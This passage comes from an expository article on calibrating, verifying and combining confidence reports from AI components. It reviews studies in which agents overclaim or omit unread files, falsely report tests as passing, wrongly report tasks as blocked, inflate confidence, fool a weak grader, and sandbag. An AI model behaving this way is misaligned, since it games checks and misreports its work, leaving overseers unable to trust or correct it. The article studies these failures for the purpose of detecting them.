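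With this step before reinforcement learning, the ECE for Qwen3-8B fell from 14.5% to 8.6% on mathematics and from 31.2% to 18.2% on unfamiliar tasks. Wang and colleagues also added the step to four other training methods, and the ECE on unfamiliar tasks remained between 17% and 19% for all five.

A smaller experiment failed for a similar reason. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to report how consistently it answered trivia questions correctly. He pre-registered the study, fixing the method and the test for success before collecting the evaluation data. Before training, 97.7% of the model's confidence reports were at or near the maximum, and its AUROC was 0.554.

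In one study, Gemma answered each of 2,000 questions ten times and was then trained to report confidence based on how many of its ten answers were correct. The study's plan excluded every question on which Gemma's most common answer was wrong, to avoid teaching it false answers. This removed almost all the low-confidence examples, so the model learned to report about 95% regardless of the question. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy dropped from 57.2% to 49.6%, so the study failed by its own criteria.

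Cacioli then put the excluded questions back, which was not part of the original plan, and AUROC rose to 0.774. With the same training but shuffled confidence targets, AUROC was 0.501, which is good evidence that the targets caused the gain. The model now almost always reported either 5% or 95% confidence. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it marked 5% and 77.1% of those it marked 95%, so its reported confidence ranked answers fairly well but was poorly calibrated. Accuracy was still only 49.7%, and the result comes from one run of one small model.

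Counting correct answers requires an answer key, although Cacioli describes the targets as coming from the model's own samples rather than an outside source of truth. Measuring agreement among the ten answers would not require a key, but it would reward a component that always made the same mistake. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for training models to describe their own behaviour consistently, often without an outside source of truth. It recommends keeping an ordinary training objective alongside consistency, because a model can satisfy consistency alone in trivial ways.

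### Correcting the number from past results

A coordinator can improve Gemma's two confidence numbers without retraining the model, by reading 95% as 77% and 5% as 22%. This method, *recalibration*, replaces a reported number with the share of similar past claims that turned out to be true. It needs only the component's reports and their outcomes, so it also works with closed models.

Suppose, as before, that 70 of the 100 claims the security component reported at 0.9 were true. The corrected value is 0.70, with a standard error of

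$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{100}} \approx 0.046$$

A coordinator that accepts claims only at 0.8 or above would accept this claim at its reported confidence but reject it at the corrected one. Even the top of the 95% margin, about 0.79, is below the threshold.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model's forecasts came true 70% of the time when its stated confidence was 0.93, and 44% of the time when it was 0.75. Confidence estimates from a probe of the model's hidden states had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. Both ranked the forecasts by likelihood about equally well, so adjusting the stated confidence using past results might have achieved much of this improvement without access to the model's internals.

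With several confidence levels, chance can put the observed frequencies in the wrong order. *Isotonic regression* handles this by merging neighbouring levels until the corrected values never fall as the reported ones rise. Miao and Ungar used it on their probe's estimates. In this invented record, it merges 0.7 and 0.8:

| Reported | Past claims | True | Share true | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
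| 0.6 | 40 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 31 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 29 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If there are too few claims at each level, *temperature scaling* can fit a single number $T$ to the whole record:

$$\log \frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{1}{T} \log \frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $c$ is the reported confidence and $c'$ the corrected one. A $T$ of 2.59 turns 0.9 into 0.70. It also turns the faulty security report's 0.97 into 0.79, which would narrowly fail the threshold. The 0.79 is less reliable, because it assumes that the pattern of overconfidence at 0.9 also holds at 0.97.

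Neither correction helps the coordinator tell true claims from false ones when the component reported them at the same confidence level. The coordinator still needs a further check for that, such as running the published attack on the test copy of the shop.

### Conformal methods

Sometimes the coordinator can act on several possible answers and doesn't need the exact probability of each. *Conformal methods* use past results to choose a set of answers that includes the right one with a specified probability. If $Y$ is the right answer, $C(X)$ is the set for question $X$, and $\alpha$ is the acceptable error rate, the guarantee is

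$$\Pr(Y \in C(X)) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

Suppose the company has 100 past questions about package names and now knows the right answers. For each one, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the component gave the right name, so high scores indicate bad mistakes. For 90% coverage, it sorts the scores and takes the one at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 101 \times 0.9 \rceil = 91$$

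If that score is 0.68, the set for a new question includes every name with a probability of at least 0.32. In the earlier near-tie, the set contains "example-cart" at 0.36 and "example-cart-core" at 0.34, so the coordinator searches under both and finds the flaw. When the component gives one name a probability of 0.95, the set contains only that name.

The guarantee requires that the new question come from the same mix as the past ones. It also requires at least nine past cases for 90% coverage, because with fewer the method has to include every answer. The probabilities don't have to be calibrated, but poor ones make the sets of answers larger.

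The 90% is an average over all questions. If 80 of 100 questions are easy and their sets always contain the right answer, the sets for the other 20 could miss it half the time and the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the sets with a single name, which a coordinator is most likely to act on without further checks.

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, regard such corrections as a sign that companies are using the wrong kind of model. They argue that language models learn how people express confidence, not how often people are right when they do. The three are affiliated with a company, Duo Dimensio, and describe a system of the kind they recommend. Kumaran and colleagues' results count against the strongest version of this argument, because the confidence Gemma reported partly reflected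 an assessment of its own answer. A coordinator can use reported confidence whether or not it reflects such an assessment, provided its relation to past outcomes is stable.

### New versions and missing outcomes

The relation between reported confidence and accuracy can change when the task changes. Training is also vulnerable to such changes. Even the second model that Damani and colleagues trained only to estimate confidence made large errors on unfamiliar questions.

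When release 13 of the security component replaces release 12, the company has to start a new record. It can build a provisional one within hours by running the new release on stored inputs from old claims whose outcomes it knows, provided the old answers weren't in the new model's training data. Until it has that record, the coordinator should mark the reported confidence as uncorrected and require separate evidence for important claims.

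Finding out whether a claim is true is often harder than collecting the report. A test can show within an hour whether the published attack works, but a missed vulnerability may stay hidden for months. Suppose 30 of the 100 claims reported with 0.9 confidence are false, but the company has discovered only 10 of them. If it counts the other 90 as true, the component looks perfectly calibrated. The company should count a claim as true only after a check that would have exposed an error, and leave claims without such a check unresolved.

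The threshold can also prevent the company from learning whether a blocked claim was true. If the coordinator rejects an upgrade because the corrected value is 0.70, nobody may find out whether the upgrade was safe. The record then grows only from accepted claims, and the company has no way to see that a component has improved. Checking a random sample of claims, including blocked ones, would avoid this but take some of the engineers' time.

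### When acceptance pays

A component also has an incentive to inflate its reported confidence if its reward depends on acceptance. This can happen during training, or when a supplier adjusts its product because customers pay for each accepted result. Suppose a claim has a 60% chance of being true and the acceptance threshold is 0.8. Under the Brier penalty, reporting 0.8 instead of 0.6 lowers the expected reward by $(0.8 - 0.6)^2 = 0.04$, so inflation is worthwhile if the bonus for acceptance exceeds 0.04. These studies do not test that incentive directly, but Miao and Ungar cite earlier work in which training on human preferences raised stated confidence.

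Recalibration removes the advantage of inflating confidence if the component inflates every number in the same way. If it starts reporting 0.9 for claims that are true 60% of the time, the corrected value eventually falls to 0.60. But the correction lags, and it can't recover distinctions that inflation has erased. For example, 100 claims reported at 0.9 might include 50 that are 90% likely to be true and 50 that are 50% likely. On average, 45 + 25 = 70 of them would be true, so the coordinator would correct them all to 0.70 and block the more reliable 50 along with the rest.

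A supplier could also improve its record with easy claims, such as "version 5.0.0 exists", and then use that record to gain trust in difficult ones. The company can limit this by keeping separate records for each kind of claim and choosing for itself which claims to score. It should also base any payment for confidence on a proper scoring rule applied to outcomes, with no bonus for acceptance.

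## Do components report what they left undone?

A scoring rule can reward or penalise only the claims a component makes. If the security component never opens the maintainers' notices and leaves this out of its residuals, there is no claim to score, and the coordinator may assume the notices contained nothing important.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents fail to disclose such gaps. Its test suite, OverclaimBench, has five tasks, each requiring an agent to review a set of files and write a one-page brief. The two document tasks are vetting 240 mathematical proofs and planning a software team's work from 519 documents. The three code tasks are a security audit, a review of infrastructure settings, and a decision on whether to release a payments service. Every prompt asks the agent to report how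 it scoped its review.

The researchers ran eight proprietary models in their makers' command-line software and four open-weight models in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks. This left 1,140 runs.

### Admission, omission and overclaim

To measure coverage, a program searched the agent's tool output for lines of text that occur in only one file. A file counted as touched if at least one such line appeared, whether the main agent or a subagent had retrieved it. By this measure, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). A judging model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the coverage record with the agent's final message and saved report, and put each incomplete run into one of three categories.

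| Category | What the agent's report does | Example | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Discloses the gap | Claude Opus 5 reported reading 74 of 240 proofs line by line and named the largest unread group | 19.6% |
| Omission | Neither discloses the gap nor claims to have read everything | GPT-5.6-terra reported that it "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but not that it had left 85 unopened | 27.5% |
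| Overclaim | Explicitly claims a full reading | Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to have read all 240 proofs in full after opening one | 52.8% |

Smyth and colleagues class both omissions and overclaims as *misleading*. Together, the two made up 80.4% of incomplete runs, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The balance between them varied by model. Grok-4.6 omitted the gap in 54 of its 82 incomplete runs and overclaimed in 8. Claude Opus 5 had no omissions, but it overclaimed in 36 runs and admitted the gap in 25.

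Identifying an overclaim means comparing the report with a record already available to the agent, so the agent could have made the same comparison before answering. The definition doesn't depend on whether the agent meant to deceive.

The judge is a possible source of error. Smyth and colleagues had it classify each incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of runs, though consistent verdicts could still be wrong. Most disagreements were about whether a run was an omission or an overclaim, so the 80.4% figure for misleading runs is more reliable than the 52.8% for overclaims alone.

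The coverage measure is lenient because it can count a whole file as covered when a run has retrieved only one line of it. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% retrieved less than half of the lines, and only 19.3% of all runs retrieved every line. Many more reviews would therefore have counted as incomplete under a stricter measure. But a run that missed one file out of 519 counts as incomplete, just like a run that opened hardly any.

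The rates also depend on the tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. The results are strong evidence that current agents can misreport long, tedious reviews, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

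### What the unread files concealed

Each task contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. The table shows how often agents failed to report them.

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Omission | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Overclaim | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Admission | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

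Runs that overclaimed missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of runs that touched every file. The false claim is unlikely to be the cause, since runs that admitted a gap missed even more. Part of the high miss rate in those runs comes from the proof task, which had more admissions and defects that were harder to spot. Detection depended on whether the agent had retrieved the evidence. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had retrieved all the relevant lines, and only 1.8% otherwise.

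An admission of unfinished work is still much more useful to a coordinator. Claude Opus 5 named 113 unread proofs as the main gap in its review, so a coordinator could have sent another component to read them. Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to have read all 240, which would have given a coordinator no reason to send one.

Complete coverage would not have caught every defect. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof, it sometimes restated the faulty step correctly, approved the proof, and claimed to have checked it line by line. The tool log would show that the model had received the file, but not that it had judged its own corrected version instead of the written proof.

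### When subagents do the reading

In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in 600 runs and prohibited them in another 600. They tested three Claude models and three GPT models on the same five tasks.

| Measure | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
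| Misleading reviews | 276 | 183 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

The researchers conclude that subagents increase coverage without improving honesty. That is true of the incomplete reviews, but far more reviews were complete with subagents, so a coordinator would also have received fewer misleading reports overall. The drop in admissions of incompleteness, from 66 to 12, is worrying. With subagents, the misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 65% to 88% for the Claude models. For the GPT models, it was above 90% with or without subagents.

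One possible explanation, which the experiment didn't test, is that the main agent relied on what its subagents told it. Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Claude Opus 5, as quoted by Smyth and colleagues, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", though the quoted sentence doesn't give a rate. Anthropic reports that its own automated audit found a later model, Mythos 5.1, less likely than previous models to falsely claim it had completed work. This finding concerns completion claims in general, so it doesn't show that the model checks what its subagents report.

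Checking subagents' findings can expose false alarms but not skipped files, because a skipped file produces no finding to check. In one release review, Claude Fable 5 used six subagents and reported that it had checked every serious finding against the source code. The subagents had in fact covered everything, but to know this, a coordinator would need the surrounding system to keep a record of what each subagent opened.

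### Reports from real coding work

OverclaimBench uses invented tasks. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and kept the 16,118 with enough evidence. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming that a test had passed or a feature was ready.

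That is a share of complaints, not of sessions, and it leaves out every false report that the developer believed or silently corrected. The share rose over time, but the rise was not statistically significant within either editor-based or command-line sessions. Much of the overall rise may come from a shift toward command-line sessions, where self-reporting problems made up more of the complaints.

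Agents rarely correct themselves unprompted. Of the 1,504 episodes of all kinds with a visible resolution, they did so in only 2.99%, while 91.49% needed an objection from the developer. A coordinator that accepts reports unchallenged can't count on agents to correct them later.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 work reports with the records of the work that preceded them. The reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that developers had agreed to make public. The researchers sampled sessions at random to find problems that nobody had complained about. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was contradicted by the records or went beyond what they supported, and 57 reports had three or more such claims. The true share could be higher, because the researchers left a claim unresolved when they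 lacked the evidence to judge it.

Yang and colleagues classified these problems using a different set of 339 claims. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted the problem.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported that a plugin should start normally, but had tested it only with a stand-in for the real client |
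| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported "All clean" on the basis of a line showing only that a checking tool had run |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presented a suspected cause of silent audio as established |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new version as deployed and healthy, but the health check covered the old one |

Some claims belong to more than one category. The shares describe problems that users noticed and agents admitted, so they may differ for problems that go unnoticed.

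Most of these agents had done real work. The plugin test succeeded, in 19 milliseconds, but the agent claimed more than the test showed. The user relied on its report and tried the plugin at once, and it hung. Yang and colleagues suggest reporting the result obtained with the stand-in client and adding that startup in the real program remains to be checked. In the terms used for the library upgrade, this would turn one overstated claim into a supported claim and a residual.

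After a challenge, sorting out these errors took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded computer time, although the median time was 5.6 minutes.

### Checking the report against the work

The same researchers built FaithDetector, which gives GPT-6 Astra the report, the record of the work, and instructions based on the four categories. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

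| Measure | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| F1, averaged over faithful and unfaithful claims | 93.1% | 80.4% |

The improvement is large enough to suggest that a checker benefits from specific questions, such as whether a test result belongs to the version named in the report. But Yang and colleagues wrote both the categories and the reference labels, and they acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector. The detector also tends to be too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation command had created a certain file because nobody had looked for the file afterwards, although the command normally creates it.

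A detector like this could check each component's report before the coordinator used it. It would need the work record as well as the report, and it would still miss about one in eight unfaithful claims.

### Done, blocked or impossible

A component can also report an obstacle that does not exist. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) classify such errors in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*. In their system, a worker agent translates programs from C into Rust and reports a status after each attempt. They compare what the worker reports with what may be true.

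| Reported status | When it is accurate | When it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Done | All tests pass and the code review is clean | *False completion*: tests fail or are missing |
| Blocked | The bug is too complex and needs a major redesign | *False blocking*: the worker could continue |
| More work needed | More tests pass after each attempt | Repeated attempts change nothing |
| Infeasible | Safe Rust has no equivalent | An alternative exists |

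A fifth status, "error", covers crashes and unreadable output. The table classifies the faults without counting them, so it doesn't show whether false completion is more common than false blocking.

The worker's reported status determines what happens next. If the status is "done", one agent runs the tests and another reviews the code. If it is "blocked" or "more work needed", a managing agent looks at earlier attempts to see whether the worker is making progress, then suggests a next step. If it is "infeasible", the system always asks for outside help, usually from a person, because the solution may require changing the goal.

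One worker wrongly reported that removing unsafe code from a program was infeasible, but the user disagreed and suggested another approach. It later claimed several times to be done while unsafe code remained, and the system called on the user again.

Checking a component's claim that its work is "done" confirms only what the checks test. All six finished translations passed every test the system had been given, but only 62% to 92% of the tests the researchers had kept hidden. For the library upgrade, the test component's report should therefore state which parts of the shop its tests cover, not just that all tests passed.

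### Training a separate honest report

All of these checks assume that the component's own report can't be relied on. The opposing view is that developers can train a model to report honestly if they separate the report from the work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to do this. After the model has answered, a message asks it for a *confession*, which has three parts:

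- the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, including implicit ones
- an assessment of whether the answer met each of them
- any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls

During training, a separate model scores the confession for honesty, based on whether it lists all the goals, assesses them accurately and covers the uncertainties. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a test and admits it can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for confessing.

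Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the second judge the truth is usually easier than deceiving it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Cheating then earns more reward on the main answer. Denying the cheating in the confession might also work half the time, but a model that admits it can point to the exact line where it cheated, which the judge can easily verify. If the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, honesty earns more reward on the confession.

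OpenAI tested this argument by training a model with a weak judge that could not count words well. The task was to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to fool the judge by adding false word counts to its sentences. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate during training, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

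In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, so it doesn't show what proportion of violations the model failed to confess. That proportion would be 11% if the model broke instructions in 40% of cases, and 44% if it broke them in 10%.

The follow-up by Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state that the behaviour had caused it to fail a goal. When the model had not misbehaved, training made little difference, because it rarely made false confessions before or after training. Results appeared to get worse on a test of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Most of the failures on this test were borderline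 cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid triggering a rule about high scores.

Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to a separate model that monitored the main model's behaviour for problems. In many cases the monitor did worse with confessions than with the main model's written reasoning, although confessions helped in some. The tests weren't an ideal match for confessions, since many were about what had influenced an answer rather than whether the model had done something wrong. All the results on confessions come from OpenAI, which developed the method and describes it as a proof of concept trained on a small scale.

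OpenAI reports that most missed confessions occurred when the model was confused or had not noticed its mistake. The security component's search under the library's old name was a mistake of this kind. Barak and colleagues add that a model may honestly answer the questions it is asked but fail to raise problems that nobody thought to ask about. Confessions therefore don't replace the list of required checks.

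Some models falsely confess more often than others. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about traits that nobody had trained them to have. Llama-3.3-70B wrongly confessed to four of these traits, including inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. These results are a reason to count false confessions as well as missed ones, although the study did not test OpenAI's method.

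Asking models in advance how they tend to behave is even less informative. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' direct descriptions of what they would do correlated at only 0.04 with what they did, and the models tended to understate harmful behaviour. A company should measure how much a component disclosed on past work instead of asking it how open it is.

Earlier training for honesty has not solved the problem in ordinary reports. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI had responded to false claims by its model o3 by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change and still misled readers in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The agents in OverclaimBench gave an ordinary report without a separate confession, so this result isn't direct evidence against the newer method of training models to confess. It would be useful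 to know whether a model trained that way would admit to the unread files.

### Does a residuals field increase disclosure?

None of these studies compares reports with and without a dedicated field for unresolved issues, so the field's effect on disclosure is unknown. Every OverclaimBench prompt asked about scope, so the benchmark has no comparison group of agents that were not asked. Barak and colleagues used the same confession format before and after training, so their comparison shows the effect of the training but not of the format. Yang and colleagues recommend listing what remains unverified, but say the effect on people's decisions still needs testing.

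OverclaimBench gives reasons to expect some benefit, but also some harm. In 213 runs, the agent neither disclosed that it had left files unread nor claimed to have read them all. If it had to list the status of every file, it would have to either admit that some were unread or falsely mark them as read. Agents sometimes overclaimed when asked about scope, which suggests that at least some of these omissions would become false claims. Even then, a program could check each false entry against the tool log.

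A residuals field could also fill up with standard warnings. A component that marks everything as unverified never makes a false claim of success, but its report is useless. Yang and colleagues propose a test that would expose this. An evaluator scores an overstated, an accurate and an excessively cautious report of the same finished work. All three should get the same credit for the work, but only the accurate one should get full credit for reporting.

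The surrounding system can list unread files itself, but it can't list doubts that leave no trace in the log. An empty residuals list should count as no information about such doubts until the component has a record of disclosing gaps that someone else already knew about.

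## How a coordinator can combine several reports

A coordinator can receive accurate reports and still combine them into a wrong answer, because each probability describes one claim but the decision to upgrade depends on several, whose errors may be related. To isolate that problem, we assume that every reported probability is calibrated, after correction if necessary, and that no claim has changed its meaning or lost its source before reaching the coordinator.

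### A chain of five claims

Suppose the company will upgrade only if five claims are all true, and each has a probability of 0.9. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are true is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

Without independence, the answer could be higher or lower. If no two claims are ever false together, the five 10% risks add up to 50%, which leaves 0.5. If the claims are always false together, for instance because all five rest on the same package name, the total risk is only 10%, which leaves 0.9. For any claims with probabilities $p_i$,

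$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \sum_i (1 - p_i)\right) \leq P(\text{all true}) \leq \min_i p_i$$

If ten claims each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all ten are true is about 0.35 if they are independent, and it can be anywhere from 0 to 0.9 if they are not. A coordinator that passes on the lowest probability in a chain as the probability of the whole chain is therefore reporting the most favourable case.

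The coordinator can avoid assuming independence by asking each component how likely its claim is if all the earlier claims are true. The product of the five numbers is then exactly the chance that all five claims are true. Each component therefore has to state in the confidence field which inputs it assumed were correct. A component's past accuracy can also be misleading if the company measured it only on cases where the inputs were correct.

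### When two reports agree

Suppose the engineers initially think there is a 50% chance that version 5.0.0 has a flaw that lets outsiders change prices. The security component and the release-notes component each report the flaw with a confidence of 0.8. It is easiest to combine them as odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The starting odds are 1, and each report alone would raise them to 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the two components err independently, whether or not the flaw exists, the combined odds are

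$$1 \times 4 \times 4 = 16, \qquad \frac{16}{17} \approx 0.94$$

Now suppose both components relied on the same security notice, and the only doubt is whether the notice is right. After reading the first report, the coordinator should fully expect the second whether or not the flaw exists. The second report therefore multiplies the odds by 1, so they stay at 4 and the probability stays at 0.8.

The starting probability matters too, because each report already includes it. If $o_0$ stands for the starting odds and $o_i$ for the odds in report $i$, independent reports combine to

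$$o = o_0 \prod_i \frac{o_i}{o_0}$$

If two components both start with a probability of 0.1 that a flaw exists, and each reports 0.8 after seeing independent evidence, the combined probability is 0.99. If they both start at 0.9, it is only 0.64, because the evidence lowered both components' estimates. Components that start from different assumptions need to report those assumptions.

The evidence and provenance fields can reveal the shared notice:

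```json
[
  {
    "author": "security component",
    "confidence": 0.8,
    "evidence": "database entry 0417, store/9f31",
    "derived_from": "maintainers' notice 12, store/b6e2"
  },
  {
    "author": "release-notes component",
    "confidence": 0.8,
    "evidence": "maintainers' notice 12, store/b6e2"
  }
]
```

The evidence fields list two different documents, but the link from the database entry to the notice shows that both reports have the same origin. The surrounding system should write that link where it can, because *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changed how much weight models gave a message, even when nothing authenticated the source.

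Comparing the wording of reports is not a reliable way to tell whether they come from independent sources. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no method that sees only the reports can in general tell copies from independent confirmation, because the same reports could have arisen either way. Bara also made more than 20,000 calls to a language model that reported on synthetic documents. When the number of reports from one source rose from 1 to 32, a method that treated them as independent became overconfident, and the share of its ranges that contained the true value fell from 94% to 26%. When a program looked for duplicates, changing how similar the reports looked moved its estimate of the number of sources by 1.4 on average, while quadrupling the real number moved it by only 0.04.

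### Why counting each source once can be wrong

Two components that read the same notice can make separate reading errors, so the second report may add some evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) measured how much in an artificial setting where the right answer could be calculated. Two sources each produced three reports on a yes-or-no question, and each report was right 65% of the time. The researchers varied how strongly the errors in reports from the same source were correlated. The table shows the probability that three agreeing reports from one source justify, starting from 0.5.

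| Correlation of errors | Worth in independent reports | Right probability | Counting all three | Counting one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.65 |

Shao and colleagues then told four models to count each source once. With uncorrelated errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, but their answers got worse, with the average squared distance from the right probability rising by 0.044. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 cases but improved by 0.014. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when errors were uncorrelated and better when the reports were copies. A company can test such an instruction by comparing Brier scores with and without it on claims with known outcomes.

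The prompts in this experiment gave the models the correlation, but a real coordinator usually has to estimate it. Provenance can show that two reports share a source, but not how much information the second adds to the first.

### Rules for combining reports

The odds calculation above is a simple form of *Bayesian pooling* that assumes the reports' errors are unrelated. Bayesian pooling can also handle related errors, given a model of how they are related.

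MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to diagnose bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics, shows how a convenient rule can hide this assumption. Each of its rules attached a *certainty factor* between −1 and 1 to a conclusion. Two positive factors $x$ and $y$ combined to

$$x + y(1 - x)$$

Five reports with a factor of 0.4 therefore reach $1 - 0.6^5 = 0.92$, even if all five repeat one weak source. David Heckerman showed in 1986 that the formula can be read as Bayesian pooling. If each factor equals $1 - 1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the amount by which the evidence multiplies the odds, MYCIN's rule multiplies the $\lambda$s, as if the pieces of evidence were independent. MYCIN's designers advised people to put related signs into a single rule. Experts can do this when they write every rule by hand, but a coordinator receives claims from components that may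 not know what the others have read.

*Subjective logic*, which Audun Jøsang introduced in 2001, represents lack of evidence separately from probability. An opinion has three parts, belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1. In the earlier example, two components each reported a 50% chance that the upgrade would slow the checkout page, one after forty speed tests with mixed results and the other after none. With the usual settings, the first component's twenty results each way give an opinion of about (0.48, 0.48, 0.05), while the second component's opinion is (0, 0, 1).

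Raja (2026), in *Grading the Narrators*, summarises the method as discounting trust along chains and then fusing the results. If the coordinator trusts a component with belief 0.9 and uncertainty 0.1, the component's opinion of (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) becomes (0.63, 0.09, 0.28). Less trust produces more uncertainty, not more disbelief. For two opinions that rest on separate evidence, the combined belief is

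$$b = \frac{b_1 u_2 + b_2 u_1}{u_1 + u_2 - u_1 u_2}$$

In subjective logic, two opinions of (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) that rest on separate evidence combine to give about (0.78, 0.11, 0.11). If they rest on the same evidence, the coordinator should use a different formula, which averages the opinions and leaves them at (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). The user has to decide which case applies, because subjective logic provides no way to determine whether the evidence is shared.

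*Covariance intersection*, which Julier and Uhlmann developed for combining sensor readings, works when nobody knows how the errors are related. It applies to numerical estimates with a stated spread. For two estimates of one quantity with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, it chooses a weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1 and sets

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\omega}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{1 - \omega}{\sigma_2^2}$$

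Suppose two components estimate the checkout page's load time at 210 and 230 milliseconds, each with a standard error of 10. Combining them as independent estimates gives 220 with a standard error of 7.1. Covariance intersection with equal weights also gives 220 but keeps the standard error at 10, which is large enough for any correlation as long as neither original error was understated. If the estimates are in fact independent, this overstates the combined error. If the second estimate had a standard error of 20, its best weight would be zero. The method is more useful when reports estimate several quantities and each report is precise about a different one.

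| Rule | Effect of a second, identical report | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian pooling by multiplication | Strengthens the conclusion | Errors are independent |
| MYCIN's certainty factors | Strengthens the conclusion | Errors are independent |
| Subjective logic, separate evidence | Reduces uncertainty | The reports rest on different evidence |
| Subjective logic, shared evidence | None | The reports rest on the same evidence |
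| Covariance intersection | None | Correlation is unknown and the stated errors are honest |

### Models that make the same mistakes

Reports can share an error even if the components read different documents. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second. Random wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did accurate models from different companies.

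Later studies convert this overlap into an effective number of independent models. If $n$ models are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the average of their results varies as much as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent models. As $n$ grows, this number approaches $1/\rho$, so with a correlation of 0.39 no number of models is worth more than about 2.6.

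| Models | Task | Correlation | Worth in independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from seven model families (Kohli) | Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five open-weight models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | Choosing the better of two responses | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | Choosing the better of two responses | 0.56 | 1.4 |
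| Five models (*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*) | Finding software packages relevant to cryptography | 0.52 | 1.6 |

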